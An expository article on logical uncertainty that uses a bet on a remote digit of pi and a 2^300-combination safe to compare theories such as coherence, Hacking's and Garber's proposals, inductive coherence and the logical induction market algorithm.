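# Logical uncertainty and choice among very many options

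## Agents that cannot work out everything their beliefs imply

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows. A chess player who knows the rules and can see the board may not know whether White can force a win. A programmer can read every line of a program and still not know what it will print. In both cases the answer follows from facts the person already has, but working it out takes too much computation. Research on logical uncertainty draws on decision theory, logic and theoretical computer science to study how such an agent should form beliefs and make choices.

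### Expected utility and the assumption inside it

Most work on the question starts from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* builds the theory from acts, which the agent can perform, states of the world, which it does not control, and outcomes, which result from an act and a state together. Every outcome o has a utility U(o), a number that is higher the more the agent prefers that outcome. The expected utility of an act A is the average of these utilities, weighted by probability:

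EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

The sum runs over all possible outcomes, and P_A(o) is the probability of outcome o if the agent performs A. The agent should choose an act with the highest expected utility. Suppose the probability of rain is 0.6 and a walker is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. If she takes it, she stays dry but has to carry it, which has utility 5 whether or not it rains. If she leaves it, she gets wet if it rains, which has utility 0, and otherwise stays dry with nothing to carry, which has utility 10. Taking the umbrella has expected utility 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it.

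The walker can easily see what each act leads to in each state. In general this can be very hard to work out, and the formula does not account for the effort. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate the idealisation with Alexei, a character playing a video game. The game is a function that takes a sequence of button presses and outputs a sequence of pixels. Alexei may be unsure which game he is playing, but for any given game he knows what every input would produce, so he only has to pick the input with the best result.

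A logically omniscient agent knows every logical and mathematical consequence of what it knows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, most formal models of decision making assume logical omniscience, and the problem is especially acute for expected utility theory because the axioms of probability require certainty about every theorem. A bounded agent, which has limited time and memory for computing, cannot meet that standard. The term "bounded rationality", which the economist Herbert Simon introduced in the 1950s, also covers many other ways in which people fall short of perfect rationality. Lipman's *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience* (1999) proposed modeling boundedly rational agents simply as agents who do not know all the implications of what they know.

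### Logical and empirical uncertainty

Ordinary uncertainty, about the weather or a coin toss, is empirical. It concerns what the world is like, and more computing alone would not remove it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes it from logical uncertainty using the example of a computer with one input wire and one output wire. An observer knows exactly which algorithm the computer runs but is unsure of its output. She may be unsure because the input depends on a coin toss she did not see, in which case she has to look at the coin. Or she may be unsure because the program computes whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is even or odd, and she has not done the calculation. She can settle that question by thinking alone, and if she thinks for a while without finishing, her opinion may reasonably change along the way.

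Most practical problems involve both empirical and logical uncertainty. In a card game, a player may be unsure which cards the opponent holds, which is an empirical matter, or unsure of the best reply to a given hand, which follows from the rules. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives an example from the theory of games between computer programs. A program that can read its opponent's source code may have to act before it has proved what the opponent will do, so it needs something like a probability for a statement it has neither proved nor disproved.

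Supposing a false digit of pi differs from supposing the wrong face of a coin that has already landed inside a closed box, although both the digit and the face are definite. The online essay *What's the deal with logical uncertainty* argues that if the first supposition is absurd because anything follows from a falsehood, the second should be absurd for the same reason. But "the coin shows tails" may be false and still be consistent with everything the observer knows, so she can reason from it without ever reaching a contradiction. A false statement about a digit of pi contradicts the definition of pi, which she knows, even if she has not reasoned far enough to notice.

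### A bet on a digit of pi

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes a choice in which all the uncertainty is logical. An agent chooses between two options. One pays the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi in binary, which is either 0 or 1. The other pays 0.6 for certain. For simplicity, utility equals the payment.

A logically omniscient agent faces no uncertainty about the digit bet, which has an expected utility of exactly 1 or exactly 0, depending on the digit. The only guidance from expected utility theory is therefore to compute the digit, then take the bet if its expected utility is 1 and the 0.6 if it is 0.

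Nobody can follow this advice. According to Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026), the record calculation of pi reached 314 trillion decimal digits after nearly 110 days of constant work on one server. That is about 10¹⁵ binary digits, so the digit in the bet is some 10⁸⁵ times further out. Some formulas give a single binary digit of pi without the digits before it, but the time they take still grows at least in proportion to the digit's position, and no computer could carry out 10¹⁰⁰ steps of any sort.

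An agent that cannot compute the digit can still treat it like the toss of a fair coin. The bet is then worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5, which is less than 0.6, so the agent takes the sure payment. This seems plainly right, and Oesterheld and colleagues want a theory of rational choice to give the same result, provided the agent cannot predict such digits better than chance with the computing power it has. A sequence is pseudorandom for an agent if a rule fixes every term but the agent cannot use the rule to predict the terms better than chance in the time allowed. Whether the digits of pi qualify is an unsettled mathematical question. As far as Oesterheld and colleagues know, nobody has established whether it is possible to guess the nth digit better than chance in fewer than about n steps. If some quick calculation gave the agent good reason to be 70 per cent confident of a 1, it should take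 the bet instead.

The statistician Leonard Savage, a founder of modern subjective probability theory, had raised the same worry decades earlier in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967). To comply fully with the theory, someone who must risk money on a remote digit of pi would have to compute that digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether one could improve the theory by "making allowances within it for the cost of thinking", or whether any such attempt would end in paradox. He suspected that it would but could not show it. His example is milder than the one above because a person could pay to compute the digit, and it leaves open how much computing would be worth paying for. The philosopher Ian Hacking discussed the passage and pointed out that the difficulty is "entirely general" and not specific to pi.

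A defender of the standard theory can reply that omniscience is an ideal, and that an ideal can be correct even if nobody attains it. The axioms of arithmetic, for example, set the standard for correct sums even though they are a poor way to teach children. The pi bet shows a problem with this reply. Suppose the digit is 1. By the standard of an omniscient agent, the agent that took 0.6 made a mistake, and an agent that took the digit bet on a whim chose correctly. Yet by any everyday standard, the cautious agent reasoned well and the other got lucky. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, ask for a decision theory that assesses choices by such everyday standards, which do not demand omniscience. This theory need not replace the ideal, but it would have to distinguish better from worse choices among agents that cannot do the calculation, which the ideal does not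 do.

### A safe with 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations

The pi bet has only two options, so it involves no searching. A second example does involve searching. A safe accepts n-bit numbers (strings of n zeros and ones), and exactly one of them opens it. The agent has the complete text of a program that outputs 1 for that number and 0 for any other. The program is fast, so the agent can check any single number almost at once. The agent may enter only one number into the safe. Opening the safe is worth 1 and failing is worth 0.

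If n is 20, there are 1,048,576 possible numbers. An agent that checks ten thousand a second tries them all in under two minutes. Each further bit doubles the count, so when n is 300 there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ numbers. A machine that checked a billion billion of them every second would need more than 10⁶⁴ years to finish.

An omniscient agent knows what the program outputs for every number, because that follows from the program's text. It sees one option worth 1 and a great many worth 0, so it opens the safe. A bounded agent with no reason to favour any number gives each a probability of 2⁻³⁰⁰, so it values each option at about 5 × 10⁻⁹¹ and should accept a payment of 0.01 to walk away. The two agents have the same evidence about the world, so the whole difference between 1 and 2⁻³⁰⁰ comes from computation.

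The example assumes that the agent has no better method than trying numbers one by one. This would be false for some programs. If the program only compared each number with one written out in full in its text, the agent could read the answer there. Whether a fast method exists for every program of this kind is an open problem closely related to P versus NP, the question of whether computers can quickly find every answer that they can quickly check. The safe example requires only that this agent knows no such method.

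### Running times and limits

Computer scientists describe a problem's difficulty by how the number of steps needed to solve it grows with the size of the input, usually written n. For the safe, n is the number of bits. A method runs in polynomial time if the number of steps is at most a constant times a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. It runs in exponential time if the number of steps multiplies by a fixed factor each time n goes up by one, as when an agent tries every n-bit number.

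| n | n³ | 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 8,000 | 1,048,576 |
| 50 | 125,000 | about 10¹⁵ |
| 300 | 27,000,000 | about 2 × 10⁹⁰ |

The pi bet fits the same pattern. Writing down the position 10¹⁰⁰ takes only 333 bits, but a method whose running time is proportional to the position needs about 2³³² steps, because the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of bits.

"Efficiently computable" means computable within a stated limit on running time. Garrabrant and colleagues set that limit at polynomial time, whereas Oesterheld and colleagues let the theorist choose it. Polynomial time is a rough stand-in for "feasible". At n = 300, a polynomial method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps is far slower than an exponential one that takes 2ⁿ, while an exponential method that takes 1.01ⁿ steps needs only about twenty. Theorists still distinguish polynomial from exponential time because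 the distinction does not depend on the details of the machine.

Many results in this field hold only "in the limit", as time goes to infinity. An agent's error goes to zero in the limit if, for any margin, however small, the error stays within that margin after some day. The definition puts no bound on how late that day can be. Oesterheld and colleagues require that a rational agent betting on one remote binary digit of pi after another eventually converge to even odds, provided that the digits are pseudorandom. An agent that bet wildly for the first 10¹⁰⁰ days and perfectly ever after would meet this requirement. They chose this modest goal deliberately because, in their view, no theory could state the best use of, say, ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem, or the odds at which to bet on a particular unproved conjecture.

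### Valuing an option and finding one

The two examples show different difficulties. In the pi bet, the agent can easily list its options but cannot work out what one of them is worth. With the safe, it can value any option it names but has difficulty naming the right one.

Some problems are hard mainly because each option is difficult to evaluate, and others mainly because there are so many options. A chess player seldom has more than a few dozen legal moves, but the true value of each depends on an enormous tree of replies. In the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, adding up the length of one route is easy, but thirty cities allow about 4 × 10³⁰ routes.

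The difficulties can also occur together. Suppose the safe's program took a century to run on each number. The agent could then neither try all the numbers nor check the one it was about to enter. It would have to estimate how likely each number was to work and choose using those estimates. With 2³⁰⁰ estimates to compare, the highest estimate might well be high only because it was wrong.

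## Why standard probability leaves no room for mathematical doubt

An agent that has to bet on a remote digit of pi, or enter one of 2³⁰⁰ numbers into a safe, needs probabilities for statements of arithmetic. The standard rules of probability apply to such statements, but they don't allow the probability of ½ that seemed sensible in the pi bet.

### Coherence over the sentences of arithmetic

The language of arithmetic has names for the whole numbers, symbols for addition and multiplication, and logical expressions such as "not", "or", "for every number" and "there is a number". Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms in this language. A theorem is a sentence with a proof from the axioms, and a refutable sentence is one whose negation has a proof. Almost all mathematicians believe the axioms are consistent, and the results below assume that they are. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem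 shows that, if so, some sentences are neither theorems nor refutable. The language can also describe computer programs, because logicians can encode programs as numbers. If a program halts with a certain output, Peano arithmetic proves that it does, because the record of the run can be turned into a proof.

Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, call an assignment P of probabilities to sentences coherent if it meets two conditions:

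1. If φ is a theorem, P(φ) = 1.
2. If it is a theorem that φ and ψ are not both true, P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

The first condition may look like an extra demand that one could simply drop. In fact it follows from much weaker ones. Suppose an agent gives probability 1 to the axioms of arithmetic and to the basic truths of logic, and otherwise follows the ordinary rules of probability. In one standard presentation of logic, every line of a proof is either an axiom or a sentence B that follows from two earlier lines, A and "if A then B". Suppose those two lines have probability 1. Then:

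- P(not A) = 1 − P(A) = 0.
- "If A then B" is equivalent to "not A, or B", so P(not A, or B) = 1.
- The probability of an "or" sentence is at most the sum of the probabilities of its parts, so 1 ≤ P(not A) + P(B) = P(B).

B therefore also has probability 1. The same reasoning applies to each line of a proof, so the theorem at the end has probability 1 too, whether the proof has ten lines or 10¹⁰⁰.

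Peano arithmetic proves either that the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of pi is 1 or that it is 0. A coherent agent must give probability 1 to whichever statement is the theorem, so it can never give each statement probability 1/2.

Coherence permits some uncertainty. As Garrabrant and colleagues explain, the logician Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that a coherent assignment is a weighted mixture of all the consistent ways to label every sentence of the language true or false. These all agree on the theorems and differ only on sentences that the axioms leave open. A coherent agent may give probability ½ to the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent, because the axioms cannot settle it. But the agent must be certain about anything a finite calculation would settle, and most of a bounded agent's doubts are about such things.

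### Why no program can compute coherent probabilities

No program can produce coherent probabilities for all sentences, even slowly. Suppose a program could estimate the probability of any sentence under a coherent P with an error of less than ½, and that it accepted sentences with estimates above ½ and rejected the rest. It would accept every theorem, since theorems have probability 1, and reject every refutable sentence, since those have probability 0. What it does with the remaining sentences does not matter.

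No program can separate the theorems from the refutable sentences in this way. Gödel's technique for constructing self-referential sentences yields a sentence R that Peano arithmetic proves equivalent to "the program rejects R". The program accepts or rejects R after finitely many steps, and Peano arithmetic can prove which by tracing those steps. If the program rejects R, Peano arithmetic proves that it does and therefore proves R, so the program has rejected a theorem. If the program accepts R, Peano arithmetic proves that it does and therefore refutes R, so the program has accepted a refutable sentence.

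Rough estimates do not avoid the problem, because the argument holds for any error below ½. However, it does not apply to the pi bet on its own. A program can settle any particular digit of pi by calculating it, so coherent probabilities for the digits are computable, but they take as long to find as the digits themselves. The problem with computability comes from sentences about every number, or about some unspecified number, which a finite search may never settle.

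### The Gaifman condition and Putnam's program

Beginning in the 1950s, the philosopher Hilary Putnam set out two conditions for an inductive logic, a system that assigns probabilities to sentences to reason from evidence. Its language should be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, and its probabilities should be accessible, since he regarded an inductive logic as the design for a "learning machine". In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) take the first condition to require at least the language of arithmetic and the second to require, ideally, that a program can compute the probabilities. They then ask how close an inductive logic can come to meeting both.

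Their starting point is the framework of Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, which adds empirical vocabulary to arithmetic and gives probability 1 to every arithmetical truth, provable or not. It also includes what logicians call the Gaifman condition, a rule for sentences of the form "there is a number with property ψ":

P(there is an x with ψ(x)) = limit, as n grows, of P(ψ(0) or ψ(1) or … or ψ(n))

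The Gaifman condition is natural for a sequence of observations. The probability that some swan in an endless series is black should be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that one of the first n is. In arithmetic, however, the condition can force an agent to be certain. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If it is true, a finite calculation proves each instance, so a coherent agent gives probability 0 to a counterexample among the first n numbers, for every n. By the Gaifman condition, the agent must then give probability 0 to the existence of any counterexample and probability 1 to the conjecture, even if the conjecture has no proof.

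Mercier and colleagues repeat this step for sentences with more and more layers of "every" and "some". They conclude that the only coherent assignment over pure arithmetic that satisfies the Gaifman condition gives 1 to every true sentence and 0 to every false one. The logician Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth, so no formula of arithmetic can define these probabilities either, which is a stronger limit than being uncomputable.

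Dropping the Gaifman condition is not enough to avoid this result, because it follows from another assumption of the framework, that the objects are exactly the standard numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Mercier and colleagues therefore drop that assumption and require certainty only about what Peano arithmetic can prove, which is coherence as defined above.

A partial improvement is to go through a list of all sentences, accepting each one unless the axioms and the sentences already accepted refute it, and accepting its negation if they do. This produces a consistent set of verdicts covering every sentence. A mixture of several such sets, each starting from different empirical assumptions, gives probabilities that change sensibly with evidence. These probabilities are computable in the limit, meaning that for each sentence a program can produce a sequence of guesses that approaches its probability.

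The program's output never shows how close it is to the final probabilities, though, and this is true for every coherent assignment. Mercier and colleagues prove that a program cannot even produce steadily rising minimums that converge to coherent probabilities. A minimum for "not φ" also gives a maximum for φ, so a program that could do this for every sentence could compute the probabilities themselves. They consider computability in the limit useless to finite reasoners. Statisticians also rely on results about the limit, but they usually know something about how fast their methods converge.

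Proving that suitable probabilities exist therefore does not solve the agent's problem. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) turns a wish-list for such probabilities into technical requirements and proves that some assignments meet them all, but it only briefly discusses how a reasoning agent might approximate such an assignment.

Mercier and colleagues also examine ways to keep the original framework. Gaifman and Snir had proposed calling an assignment definable if a formula defines its values on simple empirical sentences, such as "the fiftieth swan is white", because those values fix all the others. Mercier and colleagues object that this gives up on the arithmetical sentences that made the language rich. They also reject restricting the language to sentences in which every "for all" and "there is" has a stated upper bound, although computable probabilities are possible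 under that restriction. For further work, they suggest allowing inconsistent worlds, or requiring only that an agent be certain of B once it has learned both A and "if A then B". Philosophers and economists had already tried several weaker requirements of this general kind.

### Betting arguments for an agent that has not done the logic

The best-known defence of coherence concerns bets. An agent that gives X a probability of p should be willing to pay anything less than p for a ticket worth 1 if X is true and 0 if it is false. If its probabilities are incoherent, a bookmaker can offer it a set of bets that it will accept and that together lose money in every possible world. Suppose the digit in the pi bet is 0. An agent that gives probability ½ to a 1 will pay 0.49 for a ticket on the digit being 1, which pays nothing in every logically possible world.

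Ian Hacking pointed out in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967) that this argument depends on which worlds count as possible. He proposed counting every world that the agent has not yet ruled out, whether by observation or by reasoning. Until the agent calculates the digit, these include a world in which the digit is 1 and the ticket wins.

Richard Pettigrew develops the idea in *Logical Ignorance and Logical Learning* (2021). He uses Bruno de Finetti's theorem that an agent is safe from a sure betting loss exactly when its probabilities are a weighted average of the truth values in the worlds that count as possible. Suppose an agent has opinions about three sentences, A, B and C, but has not noticed that C is the sentence "A or B". It has ruled out none of the eight combinations of truth values, so any probabilities are safe, even if P(C) is lower than P(A). Once the agent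 notices what C is, four combinations remain. P(C) must now be at least as high as both P(A) and P(B), and no higher than their sum. If the agent then works out that A and B cannot both be true, P(C) must equal the sum. Betting arguments therefore still constrain an agent that has not worked out all the logic, but only according to the logical facts it has worked out.

In the pi bet, Hacking's requirement allows any probability from 0 to 1, because the agent has not ruled out either value of the digit. An agent that settles on ½ makes the sensible choice and takes the sure 0.6, but the requirement equally permits an agent to settle on 0.9 for no reason and take the bet.

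One worry is that such a lenient theory excuses laziness, since an agent that never reasons never rules anything out. Pettigrew, like Hacking before him, answers with a theorem of the statistician I. J. Good, which implies that an agent should acquire information whenever it expects the improvement in its choices to be worth more than the cost. An agent with probability ½ for each value of the digit expects to get 0.6 if it chooses now. If it first learns the digit, it expects ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.8, so it should do the calculation if that costs less than 0.2. This partly provides the allowance for the cost of thinking that Savage wanted. It also explains why omniscience might be the right standard for an ideal agent, for which calculation has no cost.

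The reply has a weakness, because the agent uses the probabilities in question to estimate the value of the calculation. An agent with an unfounded probability of 0.99 for a 1 expects 0.99 without the calculation and 0.996 with it. It will therefore give up no more than 0.006 to check, so its overconfidence makes it less likely to do the calculation that could correct it.

The theory also depends on what it means to rule out a world, which Pettigrew deliberately leaves unspecified. A person may have all the information needed to rule out a world without having put that information together. Standard models assume that an agent can instantly access everything it knows. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz would like a more realistic model that does not depend on how a particular mind works, but he is not sure one exists.

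### Entailments as facts to be learned

Daniel Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), illustrated the problem with an example from the history of science. Astronomers had known for decades about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit when Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity accounted for it, which seemed to support the theory strongly. Yet if a scientist is already certain of some evidence E, conditioning on E cannot change the probability of a hypothesis H, because P(H given E) = P(H) whenever P(E) = 1. Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, an essay in the same volume that adds to Garber's treatment, calls this a problem of "new explanation of common knowledge".

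Garber's solution is that Einstein learned a logical fact, that H entails E. Garber adds a sentence L to the language to express this fact and treats it as atomic, so its inner structure does not affect how the rules of probability apply to it. L can then have any probability, subject to the rule that if H and L are both true, so is E. For example, a scientist who is certain of E might give probability 0.2 to H and L both being true, 0.1 to H alone, 0.1 to L alone and 0.6 to neither. H and L then each have probability 0.3. After a proof of L, the probability of H rises to 0.2 / 0.3, or about 0.67.

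Garber's approach leaves out most of mathematics. If "the definition of pi entails that the digit is 1" is atomic, nothing connects it to any other fact about pi unless the theorist adds a rule, and every added rule brings back some of the omniscience that Garber wanted to remove. Some omniscience remains even without added rules. The agent must still recognise every sentence that is true purely by how it combines its parts with "and", "or" and "not", and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for that. For the pi bet, Garber's theory gives the same result as Hacking's. The new sentence may have probability 0.5 or 0.9, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either.

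### Coherence within a limited stock of sentences

Gaifman returned to the problem in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004). He requires coherence only within a limited set of sentences, so a long proof need not affect the agent's probabilities if most of its lines lie outside that set.

In the pi bet, the stock might contain only "the digit is 1", "the digit is 0" and "the digit is 1 or 0, but not both". An agent that is certain of the third sentence must give the first two probabilities that add up to 1. It cannot give 0.7 to each, but it can give them 0.9 and 0.1, or ½ each. The permitted probabilities also depend on which sentences are in the stock. If the stock also included the definition of pi and every step of the calculation, an agent certain of each step could no longer give ½ to each.

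### Impossible states inferred from choices

Lipman begins with what agents choose, and uses an example much like the pi bet. A person may take $100 or a box that is empty if the 10,000th digit of √2 is 1 and holds $200 otherwise. Suppose the digit is not 1. In the usual theory every state of the world is logically consistent, so the box pays $200 in every state and is equivalent to $200 in cash, even though a real person might well prefer the $100.

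The obvious remedy is to add states in which the digit is 1, even though these are logically impossible. But the usual theory requires the agent to have sensible preferences after learning anything the states allow. Lipman asks what an agent should prefer after learning that envelope a holds $10 more than b, b holds $10 more than c, and c holds $10 more than a. He avoids such questions by considering only the agent's choices after consistent information and inferring the impossible states from those choices. Taking the $100 is evidence that a person thinks the box may be empty, so the model includes a state in which it is empty.

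Lipman proves that if the agent's choices meet certain conditions, one can represent them as maximising expected utility over the enlarged set of states. One condition is that if information I conveys J to the agent, and J conveys K, then I conveys K. He points out that an agent with a fixed amount of time may violate this condition, because it may have time to get from I to J, or from J to K, but not from I to K. This is a serious limitation, since the theorem leaves out some agents whose only fault is a shortage of computing time.

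With this approach, nobody has to explain how a limited agent calculates over impossible states, because the states only describe whatever the agent does. For the same reason, the approach doesn't help an agent decide whether to take the pi bet. It can represent an agent that treats 0.6 as giving enough probability to a 0 and, equally well, one that takes the bet.

### Coherence in the limit

Garrabrant and colleagues instead accept that no computable assignment of probabilities is coherent. They study a program that revises its probabilities in stages, and write Mₙ(φ) for the probability it gives φ at stage n. Requiring only that these probabilities become coherent in the limit would be too weak, because the program could give a claim about a computation any probability until it had run the computation, and then correct that probability.

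Their stronger requirement, inductive coherence, concerns sequences of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on that a simple program can list, producing the nth by a time polynomial in n. It has three conditions:

1. The probability of a contradiction goes to 0.
2. If each sentence in such a sequence provably implies the next, Mₙ(φₙ) settles towards some value.
3. Given three such sequences, if for each n it is a theorem that exactly one of φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ is true, then Mₙ(φₙ) + Mₙ(ψₙ) + Mₙ(χₙ) goes to 1.

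Because the sentence changes at every stage, the program cannot wait for each proof. Suppose that every φₙ is a theorem, and let ψₙ and χₙ both be contradictions. Then at each stage it is a theorem that exactly one of the three is true. The third condition makes the sum of their probabilities go to 1, and the first makes the probabilities of the two contradictions go to 0, so Mₙ(φₙ) goes to 1. This holds even if the proofs get longer so fast that the program never catches up. Garrabrant and colleagues also show that the probability of each fixed sentence converges, and that the limiting probabilities are coherent.

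"Inductive Coherence" proves that an inductively coherent program exists by modifying an earlier algorithm of Abram Demski's. The modified algorithm draws programs at random, favouring short ones, treats their outputs as claims about which sentences are true, and keeps the claims that fit with those it has already kept. The guarantee is stated in terms of stages, not running time, and a single stage may take exponential time or longer. The guarantee also doesn't specify a stage by which the probabilities must be accurate.

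To apply inductive coherence to the pi bet, let φₙ be the sentence "the 10ⁿth binary digit of pi is 1" and ψₙ the same sentence with 0. A simple program can list both sequences, so the two probabilities must come to add up to 1. If the digits are pseudorandom, though, no fast method picks out the true sentences, and the three conditions do not determine how the agent should divide the probability between 1 and 0, because none of them concerns how often sentences of a given kind are true. An agent that has seen a long run of digits split evenly between 0 and 1 is therefore still not required to bet at even odds. Logical induction, the market-based replacement for coherence, adds this requirement, among other things.

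## Logical induction and its guarantees in the limit

Garrabrant and colleagues' *Logical Induction* derives both inductive coherence and even odds on unpredictable binary digits from a single condition on betting. The usual betting argument for coherence lets the bookmaker use any logical fact, however hard it is to work out. Their condition admits only bettors that compute within a time limit, and it lets the agent lose some money while it learns.

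### Prices, proofs and traders

Logical induction treats an agent's probabilities as prices in an imaginary stock market. Each sentence φ of arithmetic has a share that is worth 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. On day n the agent posts a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 for every sentence φ, and it must buy or sell shares at that price on request. Formally, a market is a computable sequence of these price lists, one for each day.

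A separate program, the deductive process, supplies proofs. It is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences D₁, D₂, D₃, …, each containing the one before. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. The process is like a community of mathematicians submitting machine-checked proofs to a shared database. It is slow, and the aim is for the prices to become accurate before the proofs arrive.

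A trader is a program that bets against the prices. On day n it outputs a strategy, which is a formula for how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, given all the prices up to and including that day's. The trader is efficiently computable if it can produce this formula in time polynomial in n. One simple trader compares the price of φ with the price of "not not φ". If φ is cheaper by 0.1, it buys 0.1 shares of φ and sells 0.1 shares of "not not φ". If the price of φ is higher, it does the reverse. This trader can profit whether φ is true or false.

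The number of shares in a strategy must vary continuously with the prices, so a trader cannot jump from buying to selling at a single price. This rule is needed because sentences can refer to the market's own prices. Gödel's technique yields a sentence χ that is provably equivalent to "the price of χ today is below 0.5". At any price below 0.5, a share of χ is certain to pay 1, and at 0.5 or above it is certain to pay nothing. If traders could buy at every price below 0.5 and sell at every other price, no price would balance buying and selling. A continuous trader that buys at 0.49 and sells at 0.51 must do neither at some price in between.

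### The criterion

The value of a trader's holdings depends on which sentences are true, and on any given day most sentences are unsettled. The theory therefore values the holdings in every world that is still plausible. A world assigns true or false to each sentence, and it is plausible on day n if it makes everything in Dₙ true and treats "and", "or" and "not" correctly. Hacking had likewise proposed counting every world that the agent has not yet ruled out.

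A trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and all the worlds plausible on each day, has a lower bound but no upper bound.

Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.5 forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Until a proof puts the sentence in the database, the trader could in principle lose everything it has paid. After that, each share is worth 1 in every plausible world, so the trader exploits the market by gaining 0.5 a day without limit.

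A trader can exploit a market even if none of its shares ever pays out. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but neither proves nor refutes φ or ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 0.2 and ten of ψ at 0.3, for a total of 5. Once "φ or ψ" is in the database, at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the holdings are worth at least 10. If the prices don't change, the trader can repeat the purchase indefinitely.

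A market satisfies the logical induction criterion relative to a deductive process, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it relative to that process. Traders may still make money from a logical inductor, even a great deal, as long as each one's gains eventually stop growing.

### An algorithm that meets the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Their algorithm combines all the efficient traders into one and sets each day's prices so that this combined trader gains almost nothing.

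The algorithm first lists the traders, one for each pair of a program and a polynomial. On day n, it runs a trader's program for at most the number of steps given by the polynomial at n. If the program has not produced a valid strategy by then, the trader makes no trades that day. Every efficiently computable trader appears on this list. The kth trader starts on day k, so only finitely many are active on any day.

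Next the algorithm caps the traders' losses. For each trader and each whole number b, it makes a copy of the trader with a budget of b. If a trade could push the copy's total losses above b in some plausible world, the algorithm scales the trade down until it can't. A trader that exploits the market has limited losses, so a copy with a large enough budget makes exactly the same trades and also exploits the market.

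The algorithm then adds the copies together, giving the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. The combined trader can never lose more than the sum of b × 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ over all k and b, which is 2. If any copy exploits the market, the combined trader does too, because it receives a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited gains and can lose at most 2 on the other copies.

The last step is to find prices at which the combined trader cannot gain. Given any list of prices for the sentences it trades that day, we can define a new list by adding to each price the number of shares the combined trader would buy at the listed prices, or subtracting the number it would sell, and cutting the result off at 0 and 1. This rule is continuous because the strategies are, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one list unchanged. At an unchanged list, the combined trader buys a sentence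 only if its price is 1 and sells it only if its price is 0, and neither trade can make a profit in any world.

With a single sentence and two traders, the fixed point is a kind of weighted average. Suppose that at price p the first trader buys 0.6 − p shares, selling if this is negative, and the second, which has a third of the first's weight, buys (0.2 − p)/3. Their trades cancel when p is 0.5, because the first then buys a tenth of a share and the second sells a tenth.

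The exact fixed point may involve irrational numbers, so the algorithm searches lists of fractions until it finds one at which the combined trader would gain at most 2⁻ⁿ on day n, no matter which sentences are true. These gains add up to less than 1 over all days, so the combined trader does not exploit the market, and therefore no efficient trader does.

In this algorithm, the deductive process affects the prices only through the budgets. The price-setting step treats all worlds alike, including inconsistent ones. A proof rules out worlds, which changes how much each trader can still afford to lose. Traders that have bet against theorems run short of money and lose their influence on the prices.

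### How a price of 0.3 rises to 0.5

Let φₙ be the sentence "the 10ⁿth binary digit of pi is 1", and suppose the market keeps pricing φₙ at 0.3 on day n, although half of these sentences are true. A trader buys one share of the current sentence, waits for a proof that settles it, and then buys a share of whichever sentence is current then, so it never holds more than one unsettled share. The figures below are from a typical run, with the unsettled share counted as worthless.

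| Purchases settled | Sentences that proved true | Total paid | Net worth in the worst plausible world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 3.30 | −0.30 |
| 100 | 48 | 30.30 | 17.70 |
| 1,000 | 503 | 300.30 | 202.70 |

The trader buys shares at 0.3 that pay out 0.5 on average, so it gains about 0.2 per purchase. It may lose at first, but if half the sentences it buys turn out to be true in the long run, its net worth has a lower bound and no upper bound. A market that kept pricing these sentences at 0.3 forever would therefore not be a logical inductor.

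The waiting is essential. Suppose that the proof settling φₙ arrives on day 10ⁿ. By day 1,000, a trader that bought a share every day would have paid 300, but only the first three sentences would be settled. In the plausible world where the other 997 are false, it has lost at least 297. This possible loss keeps growing, so the impatient trader does not exploit the market even though its bets are good. The patient trader keeps its risk small but has to wait a very long time. Its first purchase, on day 1, settles on day 10. Its second, on day 10, settles on day 10¹⁰, and its third settles on a day whose number is a 1 followed by ten billion zeros.

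In the algorithm, the price could stay at 0.3 only if other traders sold as many shares as this one wanted to buy. Those sellers would receive 0.3 for shares worth 0.5 on average. Because their losses are capped, they would eventually have to stop, and the price that balances purchases and sales would rise.

To meet the continuity rule, the trader might buy a full share at any price up to 0.3, a linearly decreasing fraction between 0.3 and 0.4, and nothing at 0.4 or above. It would then stop pushing the price up at 0.4. But the list also contains traders that stop only at 0.49, at 0.499, and so on, as well as traders that sell whenever the price is too high. The price of φₙ on day n must therefore converge to 0.5.

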